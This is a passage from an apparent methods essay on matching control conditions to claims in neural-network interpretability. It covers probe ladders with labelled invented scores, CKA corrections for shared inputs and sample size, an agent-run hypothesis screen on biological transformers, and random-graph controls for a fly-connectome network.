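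| An untrained network matches V1 better than a trained one because its normalization isn't working | Initial checkpoint with calibrated normalization | Starting weights | Whether working normalization removes the lead | The effect of average voxel responses |
| A saliency map depends on what the network learned | Randomizing layers from the output down | Image, architecture, lower layers until their turn | Whether the map responds to the weights | How much it should change |

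In the row on untrained transformers, A is the transformer's processing and B is what can be counted in the sentence. The control therefore uses only those counts, without a random network.

### How a mismatched control misleads

If a control removes another property along with the one being tested, the researcher attributes the effects of both to the one being tested. In the medical studies, for example, comparison with a fresh initialization made some of the speedup from weight scale look like an effect of the pretrained features. Comparing BERT with a fully random copy has the same problem if the claim is about BERT's layers, because the copy also lacks trained embeddings.

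A control that keeps some of the training being tested hides part of what that training contributed. For example, a control for whether training taught Pythia geography has this problem if it keeps the model's trained embeddings. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoder has the same problem because its directions could still change during training.

Almost any trained network looks good next to a control whose activations have collapsed, meaning they barely differ between inputs. For example, InferSent's lead over a random LSTM grew from 2.2 points to 15.1 when the random weights were very large. Before interpreting a large lead, a researcher should check that the random network still distinguishes its inputs. Collapse can also help the control, as it did the untrained network in the solar wind study.

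Even a well-built control can't correct an unsuitable analysis, which may exaggerate or hide learning. The test for number-selective units counted many units that also responded to dot size or density, in both trained and random networks. A benchmark that hardly depended on word order hid much of what SkipThought had learned about word order.

### Reading a ladder of controls

Several controls can form a ladder, in which each keeps more of the trained network than the one below it. The invented scores here give the accuracy of a sentiment probe on the fourth layer of a language model, averaged over 20 draws for each random control.

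| System | Invented accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50 |
| Random projection of the word counts | 67 |
| Fresh initialization | 65 |
| Moment-matched redraw of all weights | 69 |
| Trained embeddings, moment-matched redraw of the rest | 77 |
| Trained network | 84 |

Each claim has its own difference:

| Claim | Difference | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The layer carries information about sentiment | Trained − chance | 34 |
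| Word counts are enough to beat guessing | Random projection − chance | 17 |
| The untrained architecture adds to the word counts | Fresh initialization − random projection | −2 |
| Training made sentiment easier to read | Trained − fresh initialization | 19 |
| The arrangement of the weights matters, not just their scale | Trained − moment-matched redraw | 15 |
| The trained embeddings help even below random layers | Embeddings kept − moment-matched redraw | 8 |
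| The trained layers add to the trained embeddings | Trained − embeddings kept | 7 |

Both numbers are correct, but they support different claims. Reporting only the 34 points could leave readers thinking that training supplied all of them, while reporting only the 7 might suggest that training hardly mattered.

The ladder's split of 8 points for the embeddings and 7 for the layers can depend on which the researcher restores first. If another control, with redrawn embeddings below the trained layers, scores 70, then the trained layers add only 1 point to redrawn embeddings (70 − 69), compared with 7 to trained ones. The trained embeddings add 8 points below random layers but 14 below trained layers (84 − 70). The total is 15 points in either order. The layers and embeddings learned to work together, so some of the gain requires both.

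Neighbouring differences also share a score. If the moment-matched redraw scored a point too low by chance, the effect of scale would appear a point smaller and the effect of the embeddings a point larger. The researcher should therefore decide which difference tests her claim before she sees the scores, and report the uncertainty of that difference.

### Whether two networks share a representation

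The rule also applies to claims about a pair of networks, such as "these two networks learned the same representation". A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher gives both networks the same n inputs and subtracts each unit's mean. For each network, she then makes a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. If K and L are the two tables,

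CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if both networks treat the same inputs as similar to the same degree, up to an overall scale.

A high score may come from the input itself. Two photographs of snow have similar pixels, so they may produce similar activations in any network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding different noise to the weights of a pretrained ResNet-18. In the first layer, the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on other photographs had a CKA of 0.95. They then used regression to remove the similarity between the images' pixels from each network's table of similarities between images. The scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

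Cui and colleagues also tested whether CKA could distinguish 50 pairs of separately trained networks from random ones. The random networks were copies of the pretrained one with either shuffled weights or very large added noise. In the third block of layers, ordinary CKA distinguished all 50 trained pairs from the shuffled networks but none from the noisy ones, so its result depended on how the random networks were built. With the pixel similarity removed, CKA distinguished all 50 pairs from both. Beyond the fourth block, hardly any pairs could be distinguished under any method, so the correction worked mainly for early layers.

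The number of inputs is another rival. If the researcher shuffles one network's inputs, so that row i of K and row i of L no longer come from the same input, CKA should ideally fall to zero. Instead, its expected value is

√(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensionalities of the two sets of activations. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) gives this formula. With an effective dimensionality of 10 in both networks, unrelated activations would average about 0.01 over 1,000 inputs but 0.53 over 20. The 0.99 and 0.95 come from a demonstration with 20 images, so the small sample may have inflated both.

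In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used shuffling to re-examine the idea that networks converge on one representation of the world as they improve. They compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. A deeper model has more pairs, so its maximum is more likely to be high. To account for this, they applied the same shuffle to all of one model's layers and recomputed the maximum, repeating this for each shuffle. They then subtracted the threshold that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded and rescaled the result so that perfect agreement still scored 1.

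The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before this correction and 0.45 after it. A local measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, still correlated with ability at about 0.85 after correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

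Shuffling the input pairs is the right control if the rival explanation is width, depth or sample size, since it leaves each network's activations intact. It doesn't test whether the agreement came from learning, because it also destroys any agreement that comes from the inputs. Captions that mention snow tend to accompany white pictures, so even untrained models might agree slightly. Measuring this untrained agreement requires random networks with correctly paired inputs.

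*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) reports both controls for three image classifiers. One compares each trained network with an untrained network of the same architecture, and the other shuffles the inputs. The table gives the range over the three architectures.

| Measure | Shuffled inputs | Trained and untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, corrected for sample size | 0.00002 to 0.0005 | 0.010 to 0.058 |
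| Representational similarity | −0.006 to −0.003 | 0.015 to 0.181 |
| Distance correlation | 0.000 to 0.024 | 0.127 to 0.296 |
| Bures similarity | 0.264 to 0.294 | 0.129 to 0.383 |

A shuffle control can't replace a random-weight control. Distance correlation is almost zero for shuffled inputs but reaches 0.296 between a trained and an untrained network, so a researcher who ran only the shuffle could mistake a score of 0.3 for evidence of shared learning.

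Bures similarity stays well above zero under both controls. It measures how closely two sets of activations line up after the best rotation, and with hundreds of dimensions, some rotation will line up even unrelated activations fairly well. Pairs of different trained architectures scored 0.478 to 0.595, and Armenta draws no conclusion about shared structure from these values. For ResNet-152, the untrained comparison scored 0.129, below the 0.278 for shuffled inputs. The baseline probably depends on the spectra of the two networks, so each pair needs its own baseline. These control scores are single estimates from 2,048 images, without uncertainty intervals.

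Control scores near zero also make ratios misleading. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models align 30 to 100 times as strongly as randomly initialized ones, and credits this to learning rather than architecture. The control suits that claim because it keeps the architecture. But in Armenta's data, with the same trained score, a control score of 0.010 instead of 0.058 would make the ratio almost six times larger while hardly changing the difference between the trained and control scores.

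CKA also requires both sets of activations to come from the same inputs. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* shows what can happen when they don't, using agents that play video games. It compared one network's activations for 1,024 observations from training levels with those for 1,024 observations from new levels. The scores were 13 to 86 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. Comparing training levels with other training levels at the same time steps gave the same value, so the scores reflected how far into the game each observation was and aren't evidence that the network represents new levels much as it represents familiar ones. The shuffle destroyed this alignment in time along with everything else. Shuffling only among observations from the same time step would have kept it.

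### 141 hypotheses about biological models

The choice of control matters more in a large screen, because one choice can affect every result. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. Most of the hypotheses concerned how scGPT's vectors for individual genes are arranged, such as whether a gene's vector lies near those of the genes it regulates.

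About 40 hypotheses had at least a positive trend. Roughly 27 of these beat their main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest audit, which compared each result with the highest threshold from any control. In that audit, the evidence was strongest in immune tissue and marginal or negative in two lung datasets.

In one result, using a distance based on how easily a random walk moves from gene to gene improved the AUROC for picking out regulatory pairs by 0.017. But genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar vectors whether or not one regulates the other. When Kendiukhov shuffled the regulatory labels only among pairs with similar joint activity, the gain fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three tissue datasets. Here, A was regulation and B was joint activity, so this control matched the claim.

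A stricter control isn't always a better match. Tests for loops in the arrangement of the genes were significant in at least 11 of 12 layers when the comparison shuffled each feature across genes. None of 24 tests was significant when the comparison instead rewired the connections between neighbouring genes, keeping each gene's number of neighbours. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. But rewiring also breaks up clusters, which may create new loops, so the failure doesn't show that the original loops are an artifact. Failing the strictest audit is similarly hard to interpret, because it shows that at least one rival explanation could explain the result, but not which one.

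AI agents based on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 ran the screening in 52 rounds. One agent wrote and ran the code for each experiment and produced a report with a pass or fail verdict. Another read all the earlier results and proposed two to four new hypotheses. In describing the method, Kendiukhov mentions no human check of the code or verdicts and doesn't make clear whether a person or an agent chose the types of control. The scripts and reports are public, so others can check them.

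The agents recorded around 70 clear failures, which researchers often leave unpublished. But none of the controls randomized a model's weights, so the screening can't establish how much of the structure the models learned. The comparison between scGPT and Geneformer, which found a canonical correlation of 0.80, also lacked this control. Kendiukhov considers it almost certain that such agreement reflects real biology, but both models received cells from the same tissue datasets, and Cui and colleagues showed that shared inputs can make even random networks look alike. Running untrained versions of both models on the same cells would test whether shared inputs explain the agreement.

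Automation also makes it easy to search until something passes. If all 141 hypotheses were false and each had one independent test at the 5% level, about seven would pass. Requiring a pass in several tissues lowers that number, but choosing new hypotheses based on earlier results from the same data can raise it. And because one agent wrote the experiments, ran the controls and gave the verdicts, a single mistake could affect all three. One check would be to run the entire loop on a randomly initialized scGPT. Any "learned" structure the agents reported there would be a false discovery, and the number of these would help calibrate the results for the trained model.

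### A fly's wiring against random wiring

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) tested a claim about wiring rather than weights. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Researchers have built networks that copy the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system, and some have suggested that this wiring helps the networks learn. Dhiman's network had 45,669 units and about 1.5 million connections, and learned to identify the direction of a moving edge.

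The first control was a random graph with the same numbers of units, connections and self-connections as the fly network. Both networks started from weights trained on the fly's wiring. Dhiman then started both from the same kind of random weights. The final control was a stricter graph that also matched each unit's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. The table gives the control's score minus the fly network's after five training steps, so positive values favour the fly's wiring if lower error and lower activity are better.

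| Starting weights | Control graph | Error | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Same totals | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Random | Same totals | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Random | Same connections per unit | 0.000 | −0.011 |

The random graph in the initial comparison destroyed both the wiring and the fit between the wiring and the starting weights, so the effect of the fit was mistaken for an effect of the wiring. Dhiman attributes the loss of the activity advantage to the stricter graph, but random starting weights had already removed 97% of that advantage.

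The stricter graph may also have kept part of A, because Dhiman made it with only 250,000 swaps, each exchanging the targets of two connections. At most a third of the connections could have changed, so the control could have kept a benefit of the fly's wiring. This doesn't undermine the tie on error, because the graph that matched only the totals also tied, and almost all of its connections were new.

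Five or ten training steps are also very few. With the random start, both networks had errors of about 0.52 after five steps. If the error is the usual average over the two coordinates of the direction, a network that always output zero would have an error of 0.5. Perhaps neither network had learned the task by then, so a benefit could still appear later in training.
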